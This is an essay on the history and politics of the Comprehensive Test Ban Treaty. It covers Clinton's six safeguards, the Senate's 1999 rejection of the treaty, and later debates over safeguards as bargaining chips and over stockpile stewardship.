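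Clinton also said that the Energy Secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him "that we can meet the challenge" of maintaining the deterrent without testing. Victor Reis, the Energy Department official who ran the stewardship programme, gave the Senate a more cautious account. He wrote that the directors or their representatives had met Clinton's national security staff before the announcement and told them that stewardship offered "the best chance" of maintaining the stockpile under a ban, provided that support for it lasted. Hecker wrote that the laboratories had known they "could not guarantee" the stockpile's safety and reliability indefinitely without testing, and that Clinton had acknowledged the risk by adding the safeguards.

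The military gained a formal role in judging whether stewardship was working. Admiral Henry Chiles, then head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for using the weapons, had told senators that he could not assess the programme because he had not yet seen a plan. Reis's office then wrote one with Strategic Command's help. Reis recalled that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs also wanted the safeguards to name the commander, so that the commander would send his own letter about the stockpile to the Secretary of Defense each year.

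### Safeguards A to F

Clinton repeated the safeguards when he submitted the treaty on 22 September 1997. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997), a fact sheet issued that day, states that a comprehensive test ban treaty "is conditioned on" them.

| Safeguard | Clinton's promise | Compared with earlier lists |
|---|---|---|
| A | Run a science-based stewardship programme, with "a broad range of effective and continuing experimental programs", to ensure high confidence in the active stockpile | Replaces underground tests |
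| B | Keep modern laboratories and programmes in nuclear technology that will attract and retain scientists | Nearly the same wording since 1963 |
| C | Keep the "basic capability" to resume banned tests if the treaty ceases to bind the United States | Earlier lists covered tests in the atmosphere |
| D | Continue a comprehensive research programme to improve treaty monitoring | Part of a single safeguard with intelligence until 1990 |
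| E | Keep developing intelligence on nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes worldwide | The 1963 text mentioned only Soviet and Chinese activity |
| F | Be prepared to leave the treaty and test if officials lose confidence in a critical weapon type | New |

Safeguard A kept the phrase "effective and continuing" from 1990 but applied it to experiments instead of nuclear tests. In 1963 the Chiefs had wanted tests to "improve our weapons", whereas the experiments of 1995 were meant to maintain confidence in existing weapons. Only Safeguard B still suggested improvement, with its reference to "continued progress in nuclear technology".

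Safeguard D addressed a weakness in monitoring. Clinton said in 1995 that American systems would not detect very small tests with high confidence, and he proposed research to improve them. The Congressional Research Service observed that Safeguards A, B, C and F all served to maintain confidence in American warheads. Stewardship and the laboratories (A and B) would maintain it without testing, and C and F would let the country resume testing if they failed.

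Like the Chiefs in 1963, the drafters avoided numbers. They set no budget, no staffing level for the laboratories and no deadline for resuming tests.

### How Safeguard F would work

Safeguard F linked the American right to withdraw from the treaty with a yearly examination of the stockpile. *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty With Documentation* (Clinton, 1997) described the procedure at length, and the Senate's 1999 text added deadlines and stronger wording.

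Biden (1999), in *Amendment to the CTBT on the Advice and Consent of the Senate*, told senators that each year the laboratories collected 11 warheads of each of the nine deployed types. They inspected ten and took the eleventh apart, which he compared to giving ten people a thorough medical exam and dissecting an eleventh. Livermore and Los Alamos also reviewed each other's conclusions. The directors of the two laboratories and of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts, then gave their judgement to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

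The secretaries also had to consult the Nuclear Weapons Council and the commander of Strategic Command. General Eugene Habiger, who succeeded Chiles in that post, had a separate panel of former designers and officers examine the weapons part by part. Reis called them "old bulls" who tended to be more conservative than the laboratories because they had designed some of the weapons under review.

Under the 1999 text, the two secretaries would certify to the president by 31 December whether the stockpile and all its critical elements were "to a high degree of confidence, safe and reliable". The president would send the certification to Congress within 30 days. The secretaries would have to give their reasons, report what each adviser thought and include any minority view, so Congress would learn of the disagreement if they overruled a laboratory director.

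If the secretaries could not certify the stockpile, they would advise the president whether testing was necessary. They would not automatically ask for a test, since a repair, a replacement part or a different warhead might solve the problem. Tarter pointed out that most delivery systems had two suitable warhead types, such as the W87 and W78 for the Minuteman III missile, which could replace each other. He thought the country needed either such backups or a real willingness to use Safeguard F.

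The decision then passed to the president, and here the two versions differ:

- In 1997 Clinton wrote that the president, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty to conduct whatever testing was required.
- In the 1999 text, a president who determines that testing is necessary "shall consult promptly with the Senate and withdraw from the Treaty".

The second version required the president to withdraw from the treaty only if he had personally determined that testing was necessary. The text did not require him to accept the advice of a laboratory director or even of both secretaries. Biden therefore overstated the condition when he told the Senate that the president would have to withdraw if a single director refused to certify the weapons. But a president who had concluded that the country needed to test could not stay in the treaty for diplomatic reasons.

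Withdrawing from the CTBT would be simple. Like the LTBT, it lets a party leave if that party decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but it requires six months' notice instead of three. In Safeguard F, the United States declared in advance that it would treat a loss of confidence in its stockpile as such an event, so a future president would not have to come up with a justification during a crisis.

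Preparing the first test would probably take longer than the treaty's notice period for withdrawal. Tarter estimated in 1997 that the Nevada Test Site would need two to three years to resume full nuclear testing. How soon the United States could test again therefore depended less on the treaty than on Safeguard C and its funding.

Clinton ordered the yearly certification in 1995, without waiting for ratification, and by the October 1997 hearing the laboratory directors and Strategic Command had completed it twice. Tarter attached the "utmost importance" to being able to invoke the supreme-interests clause, because this reduced the risk of a policy that his laboratory would not have chosen.

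### Two years in committee

Clinton asked the Senate in January 1998 to approve the treaty that year. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said his committee would take up the CTBT only after it had voted on other agreements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. These were a group of amendments to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The administration had not yet submitted either the amendments or the protocol.

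In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking Helms to hold hearings and send the treaty to the full Senate. He declined. On 8 September Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, threatened to hold up other Senate business until the treaty reached the floor. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had meanwhile become confident that his party had the votes to defeat the treaty. On 30 September he surprised the Democrats by offering a vote on 7 October.

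The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, objected that ten hours of debate were too few. In the exchange that followed, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Helms mocked the Democrats for "running for the hills" after demanding a vote for so long. He denied that his committee had ignored the treaty, saying it had come up at 14 hearings over two years, with 17 witnesses and more than 113 pages of testimony. But those hearings were on other subjects, including the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998, relations with China, the foreign affairs budget and Iraq. Helms also said he was still waiting for the ABM Treaty documents, because he believed that treaty left Americans "naked" to missile attack.

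Dorgan answered that the treaty had been before the Senate for 737 days. He would have preferred a hearing with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the debate, but he was willing to vote the following week without one. Other Democrats were more reluctant, but their alternative was to wait for the next Congress.

### The October timetable

On 1 October the two parties agreed to bypass Helms's committee and hold a vote on 12 October after 18 hours of debate. Each party's leadership could propose only one amendment to the resolution of ratification, which left almost no room to negotiate conditions with individual senators. Biden contrasted this with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, for which senators had settled 28 conditions before the treaty reached the floor.

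The White House also complained about the haste. The Senate had given the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor, and the START I treaty on long-range weapons 19 days of hearings and five on the floor. Lott replied that senators usually debated a treaty for a day or two, and that among recent treaties only the Chemical Weapons Convention had received as many hours on the floor as the test ban. Both comparisons were fair, but the test ban had too little time in committee, where senators normally draft conditions and count votes.

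The Senate compressed what would normally have been months of hearings into three days, from 5 to 7 October. General Henry Shelton, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified to the Armed Services Committee on the second day. He began with what he called the bottom line: "The Joint Chiefs support ratification of the CTBT with the safeguards package." That sentence made clear, as the Chiefs' long statement of 1963 had not, that military support depended on the safeguards. The same day, he and the other Chiefs joined three former chairmen and a group of Nobel laureates at a White House event for the treaty, where Clinton (1999), in *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, thanked them for their support.

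The directors of the three laboratories testified on 7 October. They sounded less certain than the Energy Secretary, but when questioned they supported the treaty on condition that Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted the six safeguards.

### The attempt to postpone

Daschle and Lott both knew by 5 October that the treaty lacked the 67 votes it needed, and they began to discuss a delay. Lott insisted that Clinton request the postponement himself and promise not to bring the treaty back during the rest of his presidency. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* attributes the second demand to Republicans' fear that, without a firm promise, Clinton would use the delayed vote against them in the 2000 election.

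On 8 October the leaders of Britain, France and Germany urged the Senate to ratify the treaty in a joint newspaper article. Three days later Clinton met Lott's first condition by asking in writing for a postponement, but he refused the second because he wanted to remain free to act in a diplomatic emergency. As a compromise, Daschle then offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", by which he meant new nuclear tests in South Asia. Lott tentatively accepted on 12 October.

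The two leaders could not change the timetable on their own because the Senate had set it by unanimous consent, so all 100 senators had to agree to any change. A small group of conservatives, including Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe of Oklahoma and Robert Smith of New Hampshire, refused because they wanted the treaty defeated.

On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter asking the two leaders for a delay. Only 45 senators were Democrats, so at least 17 of the signers came from outside the party. The signers included John Warner of Virginia, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee. He opposed the treaty as written but, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999), worried about the message that an outright rejection would send abroad.

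### The amendment that nobody opposed

The October agreement had brought the treaty to the floor without Clinton's six safeguards. The Democrats had only one amendment to the resolution, and they had to use it to restore the safeguards, so they could not use it to address anyone's remaining doubts. Biden introduced it on Daschle's behalf on 12 October, complaining that it only restored what the president had originally requested.

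The amendment replaced the text of the resolution with one that gave the Senate's consent to the treaty on six conditions that would bind the president. Biden wanted to "lock them in for all time", so that Clinton's successors could not drop them. He called safeguards A, C and F probably the most important. He argued that future Congresses would have to pay for stewardship and the Nevada site, and that a president would have grounds to leave the treaty if they did not.

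Biden thus treated a condition on the president as though it also controlled Congress's spending. The resolution could state that the United States "shall maintain" a testing capability, but Congress would still decide each year how much to fund it. He acknowledged that the House of Representatives, which has no part in approving treaties, had already been reluctant to fund stewardship at the planned level.

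Helms led the opposition to the treaty, but he did not contest the amendment. "We do not have any problems with the safeguards," he told the Senate, which adopted the conditions by unanimous consent.

### The vote of 13 October

The Senate still had one procedural way to avoid the final vote. It had set the treaty aside to pass a farm spending bill, and Lott needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. If his motion failed, the treaty would stay on the calendar without a final vote. Although 62 senators had just asked for a delay, every Republican voted with Lott, and the motion passed by 55 to 45. Daschle called it "a vote to kill the test ban treaty".

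Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a Democrat and former majority leader, had asked to speak for 15 minutes before that vote, but Lott had objected. Byrd later told the Senate that he could neither approve nor reject the treaty after so little study. He would vote "present" for the first time in 41 years as a senator, hoping the treaty would return under conditions that allowed a full examination of it and any amendments.

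Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* gives the result on the resolution of ratification as 48 in favour and 51 against. The Arms Control Association lists how each senator voted:

| Party | For | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 51 | 1 |

The four Republicans in favour were John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. The independent was Robert Smith, who had helped block the postponement. The treaty fell 19 votes short. It was the first major security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War.

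The 1999 offer was formally stronger than Kennedy's. The Joint Chiefs had again made the safeguards a condition of their support. A formal condition would bind future presidents, whereas Kennedy had only given his word, and Safeguard F added a procedure for leaving the treaty, which the earlier lists lacked. No senator objected to these terms, but the treaty received 32 fewer votes than the LTBT had.

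The Democrats could learn little from the unanimous vote on the amendment about how many senators supported the treaty because of the safeguards, since opponents lost nothing by accepting them. If the treaty passed, opponents would rather have it with the conditions than without, and if it failed, the conditions would lapse. They also did not have to vote for the treaty to keep the programmes the safeguards described, because the 1993 law had established stewardship and Clinton's 1995 order had established the yearly certification. The halt to testing did not depend on the result either. Within hours of the vote on the treaty, Clinton announced that the moratorium would continue.

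## The case that safeguards are a fair price for a ban

People who still favoured safeguards after 1999 argued that banning nuclear tests carries some risk, because a warhead may develop a fault that only a test could resolve, and another country may cheat. But the treaty lets the United States reduce these risks, for example by paying for better laboratories and sensors. A senator who thinks the treaty alone is slightly too dangerous may therefore accept it together with these steps.

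Jonathan Medalia's 2009 study for the Congressional Research Service gives the fullest version of this reasoning. President Obama had promised that April to pursue ratification of the CTBT "immediately and aggressively", and a second Senate vote seemed likely. Medalia wrote for members of both parties and did not recommend how to vote. He explained how a bargain might win the 67 votes needed for ratification when argument alone would not.

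### Debate and bargaining

A senator deciding on the treaty must judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and risks, which Medalia called a net assessment. Debate can change that judgement by changing what the senator believes about the treaty, while bargaining changes what the senator is voting on.

Suppose a senator worries that ageing warheads will stop working. If supporters of the treaty point to the yearly certifications, opponents will reply that no laboratory director can guarantee the future, and the senator will still be worried. Supporters can instead bargain by offering money for the laboratories, a test site that is ready for use and a rule for leaving the treaty. The warheads may still fail, but the country would be better placed to notice and respond.

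Medalia observed that arguments rarely if ever changed either side's position in 1999. That is weak evidence for bargaining, because the timetable that year left almost no time to try it. His example of success was 1963, when Kennedy's assurances helped win over Dirksen.

Medalia calculated that the treaty's supporters needed seven or eight Republican votes in 2009, even if every Democrat voted yes. In 2007, a Democratic senator had put a statement in favour of ratification into a defence bill. Jon Kyl objected in a letter that 36 other Republicans supported, according to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009), a journal article in favour of the treaty. Those 37 senators would have been enough to block ratification.

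Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said in April 2009 that only tests or investment in a new generation of warheads could keep the stockpile safe. Medalia took this as a sign that the technical progress since 1999 had not satisfied Republicans. The treaty bans explosions but not new warheads, so its supporters might have been able to trade that investment for McConnell's vote, though he did not offer such a trade.

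### Three packages

Medalia imagined the possible bargains as a continuum and marked three packages on it.

Package A contains measures that most senators could accept, such as continuing stewardship, training new weapons scientists and designing submarines to replace the Tridents. Package B adds items that many treaty supporters dislike but would accept to gain votes. By definition, it contains whatever the 67th senator requires. Package C is so demanding that supporters no longer think the treaty is worth having.

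The treaty can pass only if the 67th senator's demands fall below the point where B turns into C. Medalia did not try to find that point, which would have required knowing what particular senators privately wanted.

Medalia argued that a successful package would have to make the treaty's supporters uncomfortable, because one they liked probably wouldn't convince anyone else. The six safeguards of 1999 fit his description of Package A, since even Helms accepted them but did not change his vote. Medalia expected general promises to win wide support again, and thought the real dispute would be over the detailed measures for carrying them out.

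He listed many such measures without assigning them to packages. Some would cost little, such as having the laboratory directors and their critics testify to Congress every year. Others were more ambitious. Barry Hannah, an official who had overseen work on a Navy warhead, suggested that crews in Nevada rehearse a nuclear test each year by preparing a shaft, lowering a dummy device and instruments into it, and sealing it. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a warhead design competition every five years. Medalia added that, to keep up their skills, the production plants could build fewer than a dozen of the resulting warheads, which the military would not deploy.

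Medalia also proposed safeguards for the production plants and for the management of the nuclear forces, which the earlier lists had not covered. The Joint Chiefs had no reason to ask for them in 1963, when the plants were straining to produce thousands of warheads and the country was rapidly building missiles and submarines. By 2009, one plant depended on a steam system that had run continuously since 1954. If such a plant failed, nobody could manufacture the warhead repairs that the laboratories designed.

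One of his suggestions would have reassured the treaty's supporters instead. A president who wanted to withdraw would have to ask Congress to approve specific tests, to be carried out within the official readiness period, and Congress would vote on the withdrawal and the tests together. This would prevent a president from leaving the treaty without an immediate need to test, so a bargain could protect both sides.

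A doubtful senator would also want a way to check that the government was keeping its promises. Medalia considered a new monitoring office, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. He was less hopeful about numerical targets. A fixed budget, for example, would show how much the government spent but not what it got for the money, and a costly problem with one warhead would take funds from everything else.

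### General Shalikashvili's proposals

In January 2000, soon after the 1999 vote, Clinton and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked John Shalikashvili to consult senators about their concerns. Shalikashvili was a retired general who had chaired the Joint Chiefs when Clinton announced the six safeguards. He delivered *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* on 5 January 2001, two weeks before Clinton left office.

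Shalikashvili identified four main concerns and recommended remedies for each:

| Concern | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| Whether the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons | A deputy national security adviser for non-proliferation; a policy coordinated with Congress and allies |
| Whether other countries could cheat | More money and intelligence effort for monitoring; faster use of new detection methods; more openness at known test sites |
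| Whether warheads would stay reliable without tests | A multi-year budget for stewardship; a repair fund for plants and laboratories; strict control of design changes; a panel of outside scientists |
| Whether a permanent ban was wise | A joint review by the administration and the Senate ten years after ratification, and every ten years after that |

Some of the remedies addressed existing gaps. The government was not funding detection of the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion in the atmosphere, and the roofs at some weapons facilities were "literally falling in". Shalikashvili also reported that a few senators wanted Safeguard F to be more explicit about certification and when the president would withdraw.

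He thought the ten-year review did the most to answer the worry about a permanent ban. The administration and the Senate would examine the state of stewardship, the means of verification and other countries' compliance. If grave doubts remained after they had tried to fix the problems, the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw. The review would give the president no new legal power, since the treaty already allowed withdrawal. But a senator uneasy about voting for a permanent commitment would know that the Senate would re-examine it on a fixed date.

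Some critics wanted to change the treaty so that it would expire unless the parties renewed it. American negotiators in Geneva had already proposed something similar, which would have let any country leave after ten years without giving a reason. According to Shalikashvili, no other American opening position drew as much criticism. Other governments did not want to accept the treaty's restrictions while the United States could leave without explanation.

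He warned that reopening the text would also invite demands from other countries, some of which would try to ban the computer simulations and subcritical experiments on which stewardship depended. A domestic review avoided this danger because it required nothing from other countries. This is probably the best argument for safeguards over treaty amendments, and it holds even if safeguards don't win many votes.

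Shalikashvili also argued that ratification would help to keep the promises. Without it, he expected attacks on stewardship in Congress, both from members who saw testing as a better or cheaper alternative to parts of the programme and from those who would support the programme only as part of a deal that included the treaty. This fear has not come true, at least for overall funding. With the treaty still unratified, Hruby (2023), in *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT*, told a conference on the treaty that stewardship had received "substantial and sustained funding" for thirty years. She headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the programme.

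Shalikashvili urged the government to start on most of his recommendations early, whatever happened to the treaty, because they would make the country safer. That was sound advice on security, but it made the recommendations less useful for winning votes, because a senator who can have the laboratories repaired without voting for the treaty has less reason to vote for it.

### The argument from stewardship's success

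In 1999 the programme promised under Safeguard A was still new. Supporters have since argued that it works, so senators can now judge the safeguard by its results.

The physicist Sidney Drell was already making this case a year after the vote. The *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Bunn, Drell and colleagues, 2000) reports that he had more confidence in the stockpile's long-term credibility than had been possible five years earlier. He based this on what scientists had learned from stewardship and on the formal yearly reviews.

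Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz made the case more candidly in *Opening Remarks at the NNSA Stockpile Stewardship Program 20th Anniversary Event* (Department of Energy, October 2015). He had sat beside the laboratory directors at the 1999 hearings, which he called a "debacle". He thought the treaty's sceptics had not been unreasonable. Henry Kissinger and two other former senior officials had written at the time that stewardship was "not sufficiently mature" for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. The directors expected it to succeed but would not guarantee it before they had the necessary tools, and Moniz thought their position was reasonable too.

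In 2014 Moniz asked the laboratories what they could tell the Senate if it held new hearings. They reported that every tool in the original plan had been built and was producing results, many better than expected. Moniz concluded that supporters now had "a much stronger case to make". According to the Arms Control Association, all three laboratory directors said at the same event that scientists knew more about nuclear weapons through stewardship than they had when the country was testing. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, had reported in *The Last U.S. Nuclear Test* (2012) that the directors had told the vice president much the same.

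George Miller's view is useful evidence because he changed his mind. In 1992, when he was a senior weapons scientist at Livermore, he told a House panel that further limits on testing would be "imprudent" until the laboratories found other ways to meet their responsibilities. He later became Livermore's director, and in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller 2025) he judged that the laboratories had found those ways and that the country did not currently need to test. He recalled that the directors had regarded stewardship as a calculated risk and had asked for specific safeguards, including the annual assessment. Miller is not a neutral judge, since he helped to develop the programme, but he also called for an extensive outside review of it.

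These statements support the treaty less directly than its advocates sometimes suggest. Miller was answering a proposal to resume testing and did not urge the Senate to ratify. The directors' remarks were about scientific knowledge. A senator could accept all these statements and still prefer the present moratorium, which the United States can end without giving six months' notice or explaining its decision to other parties.

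Supporters therefore also need to show that a binding treaty would add something. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* relies on a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that compared the worst outcomes with and without a ban. The academy judged that sophisticated weapons in the hands of many more adversaries would be far more dangerous than anything countries could achieve by cheating on a small scale. Monitoring had also improved. When North Korea tested a device of less than a kiloton in 2006, more than 20 of the treaty's stations detected it, although fewer than 60 percent of the stations were sending data at the time.

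The Obama administration mainly sought to educate the Senate about these arguments. Secretary of State John Kerry feared that as many as 85 senators were unfamiliar with the details of arms control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Arms Control Today's *Kerry, Moniz Urge Review of CTBT* (2015) reported that he wanted hearings at which scientists would "restate the case". Gottemoeller described the approach as "an open dialogue, rather than a timeline", and no vote was expected.

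In Medalia's terms, this was debate. It made sense as preparation, since senators who did not know the treaty could hardly say what would make it acceptable. But Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade newsletter, had reported that one of the Republicans' objections concerned the administration's commitment to modernising the stockpile and the weapons complex. That objection was about American policy, so a package of safeguards could have addressed it.

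### Demands meant to kill the treaty

Asking doubtful senators what they want in return for their votes lets determined opponents make demands too. They could ask for new warheads, larger plants and constant preparations for testing, then ask for more whenever supporters agreed. If supporters refused, opponents could blame them for the treaty's failure.

Medalia recognised this danger. He wrote that the treaty's supporters might see revised safeguards as a framework for "onerous demands", while opponents might fear that it would help supporters find 67 votes. He said that "either outcome is possible", depending on the bargain senators reached.

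Defenders of bargaining can add that a demand matters only if the senator making it would vote for the treaty once it was met. Supporters can ignore a senator who will vote no regardless, as long as they can find 67 votes elsewhere. It is hard to tell these senators apart in advance, because a committed opponent can negotiate for months, obtain concessions and then find another reason to vote no. Supporters can limit that risk by making their promises take effect only if the treaty does, as they did with the 1999 conditions.

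## The case that the price defeats the purpose of the ban

Some supporters of disarmament objected to the bargains because they feared that presidents would meet the demands, and that weapons development would then continue under a ban meant to stop it. They valued a test ban mainly because a country that cannot test will struggle to improve its weapons. They thought the ban would lose most of that value if the government paid its laboratories to improve weapons by other means.

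### The arms race underground

Senator George McGovern, a Democrat, made this complaint while the Senate was still debating the LTBT. On 16 September 1963 he reminded doubtful colleagues of Kennedy's assurances, then added with some exasperation that so many assurances might make a casual observer think the Senate was approving the treaty "so that we can accelerate the arms race".

The journalist I. F. Stone quoted that remark in a May 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books that developed the charge at length. "The arms race merely moved underground," he wrote. He printed the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards in full and compared them to a treaty between the military and the Kennedy administration, which he thought had proved more significant than the treaty with Moscow. The peace movement had paid the safeguards little attention, seeing them as a minor concession to the generals.

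Stone drew much of his evidence from the Senate hearings. McNamara had argued that the treaty would prolong American superiority because underground tests were costly and difficult, and the United States had more experience with them. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force expected the military budget to "probably go up as a result of the treaty, not down". General Earle Wheeler of the Army said the safeguards would cost money on top of the existing budget.

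Stone also offered an explanation for why no complete ban followed. Fear of fallout had driven the campaign against testing, especially after radioactive strontium turned up in milk. When testing moved underground, people stopped worrying about their children's health and the campaign lost most of its support. By exempting underground tests, the treaty therefore weakened the public pressure that might have led to a complete ban.

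Alva Myrdal, the Swedish disarmament negotiator, argued that a complete test ban, combined with an end to the production of nuclear material for bombs, would halt the arms race, according to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*. She could not understand why the great powers gave priority to a non-proliferation pledge instead, and she accused the superpowers of subterfuge and half-truths in the name of arms control. A later reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that many people would see the failed talks on a full ban as proof that she was right. China and France had already refused to sign the LTBT, which they regarded as superpower hypocrisy, according to Burr and Montford.

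The hearings support part of Stone's case. The administration promised more underground testing to get the Chiefs' support, and senior officers expected the competition to continue. But the hearings do not show that the safeguards caused the missile build-up that followed. McNamara told the senators that the United States would go from more than 500 missiles to over 1,700 by 1966, and Stone noted that the administration had already set this goal in 1961. The treaty did not slow the build-up. Stone's belief that Kennedy wanted no wider agreement with Khrushchev is an inference from Kennedy's narrow instructions to his negotiators.

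Stone also accepted that the military might well have found the votes to block the treaty, in which case more atmospheric testing would have been likely. John Holum, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, used this argument in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), saying that countries would still be free to test in the atmosphere if Kennedy had refused to take any step until he could achieve everything.

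The health benefit was large. Delcoigne reported in *The Test Ban Treaty*, a tenth-anniversary retrospective, that by 1970 radioactive strontium fallout was only 5 percent of the 1963 figure. Michael Wright, who had negotiated for Britain, wrote in the same collection that there was "something in" the joke that the treaty was a clean air bill. But he recalled that most of the negotiators had thought of it as arms control and a step towards stronger measures. The treaty had disappointed them in that respect, because ten years later there was still no complete ban.

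### A payoff to the laboratories

By the 1990s the critics' main target was stockpile stewardship. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, by Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida, appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology* in spring 1999, a few months before the Senate voted on the CTBT. It called the programme a "political payoff" to laboratories that had successfully resisted a comprehensive ban for decades. A more neutral term is "side payment", a concession made outside a treaty's terms to win support for it.

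Their account begins with the 1992 testing moratorium, which left the laboratories with much less to do and threatened the Nevada Test Site with closure. The laboratories could move into civilian research, where their prospects were uncertain, or find a new reason for weapons research. They chose weapons research, with help from the Energy Department and friendly members of Congress, and cited technical "challenges" that the authors considered artificial. Production plants in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee soon joined the programme, which widened its support in Congress. An unnamed insider told the authors that the department had realised the laboratories "could not pull the train" by themselves.

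The authors claimed that the government then bought the laboratories' consent to the treaty "behind closed doors" by promising the laboratories and plants $4.5 billion a year for ten years. They said roughly comparable work during the Cold War had cost an average of about $4 billion a year in 1999 dollars.

Much of this bargain was public. The sum matches the official ten-year plan, Clinton publicly pledged his support, and the laboratory directors publicly insisted on full funding. But the article cites no document for a private promise, and its account of the laboratories' motives is interpretation. Stewardship also began before the treaty negotiations, so it did not start simply as a concession to secure the CTBT, even if it later served as one.

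The link between money and consent also does not prove that the payment was improper. A director who says he can do without tests only if Congress pays for other tools may be demanding money for his support or honestly stating what the work costs, and his words would be the same in either case.

The treaty's supporters could reply that there would have been no treaty to sign without the laboratories' consent. Mello, Lichterman and Weida conceded much of this. They thought the laboratories could probably have undercut the treaty without the payoff, as they had before, and they acknowledged that most arms control groups had tolerated the bargain to get the ban. They quoted a Democratic Senate aide who thought the Nevada site and the programme's largest laser should receive nothing, but whose senator was "not going to get in the way of the CTBT". They disagreed with such people about how much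 the government had paid and what it had got in return.

### Curators instead of designers

The paper argued that a much smaller programme, which it called "curatorship", could look after the warheads. Technicians would keep inspecting the existing weapons, and when they found a faulty part, a plant would make another to the original design. Nobody would design new warheads or modify old ones, so the laboratories would not have to predict how a changed design would behave.

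They gave several technical reasons for thinking this would work. A modern warhead has a primary nuclear stage, which contains a plutonium core called a pit, and a secondary stage, which the primary sets off. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had concluded that the primaries were highly reliable and would remain so with continued inspection and, if necessary, the reuse of spare pits. Studies indicated that a pit would last at least 50 years. Inspectors had found almost no reliability problems in the secondaries, and engineers could fully test all the other parts without a nuclear explosion. Before 1992, the laboratories themselves had considered it unnecessary to explode stockpiled weapons to check their reliability, so the authors asked why the laboratories now needed a substitute for such tests.

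They proposed cutting most of the new science. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser under construction at Livermore to produce small fusion explosions, would cost $1.2 billion to build and $128 million a year to run. The Energy Department also wanted more than $500 million for weapons computing in the 2000 fiscal year. They pointed out that computers like those used to design every existing warhead would by then cost perhaps $10,000. They also argued that replacing a cracked component would give more confidence than any calculation of the crack's possible effects.

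These cuts would save about $2.6 billion a year, more than half of the $4.53 billion the department had requested. The authors also estimated what the country could save with a smaller arsenal:

| Arsenal | Energy Department savings a year | Defense Department savings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Levels set by START II, a US–Russian treaty on long-range weapons | $2.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| About 500 warheads | $2.8 billion | $4.9 billion |
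| 350 warheads and no bombers | $2.8 billion | $7.1 billion |
| None by 2015 | $3.0 billion | $12.0 billion |

The Energy Department's savings hardly change as the arsenal shrinks. If the estimates are right, most of the stewardship budget paid for research and production capacity that had little to do with the number of warheads. But the figures depend on the authors' judgement of which programmes were unnecessary, and they only outlined their calculations.

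Curatorship also depends on being able to copy old parts closely. Under the proposal, plants would use the original processes "wherever possible". That qualification is important because the United States had stopped making pits for the stockpile when production ended at the Rocky Flats plant. Spare pits would only postpone the problem. The Energy Department did not think inspection and replacement were enough. Its 1995 budget request said that without underground tests, scientists needed laboratory experiments close to the conditions inside a weapon to trust their predictions.

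The physicist Richard Garwin took a position between the two. The article quotes his view that only part of the laser's work was directly connected with stewardship, and that much of that part had more to do with maintaining expertise and with capabilities that would be useful if the treaty collapsed. The critics took this as evidence of waste. But Safeguards B and C are meant to keep scientists and prepare for the end of the treaty, so a senator who wanted those safeguards could see the same facts as a reason to build the laser.

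### Designing weapons without exploding them

The critics also had an objection that would apply even if stewardship were cheap. Two campaigning organisations, the Western States Legal Foundation and Greenpeace, raised it in April 1995, before Clinton had decided on a zero-yield treaty. In *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995) argued that the new laboratory machines were inconsistent with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires parties to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. They reasoned that a government investing billions in better ways to study weapons would have less incentive to give the weapons up.

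Article VI does not mention laboratory experiments, so the claim of a breach depends on how one reads "good faith". There was more direct evidence of American intentions. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department had told the Energy Department to maintain the ability to "design, fabricate and certify new warheads" without underground tests. Sandia's plan for 1995 to 2000 called for continued development of advanced weapons systems, which the country might not produce at once but could produce quickly if threatened.

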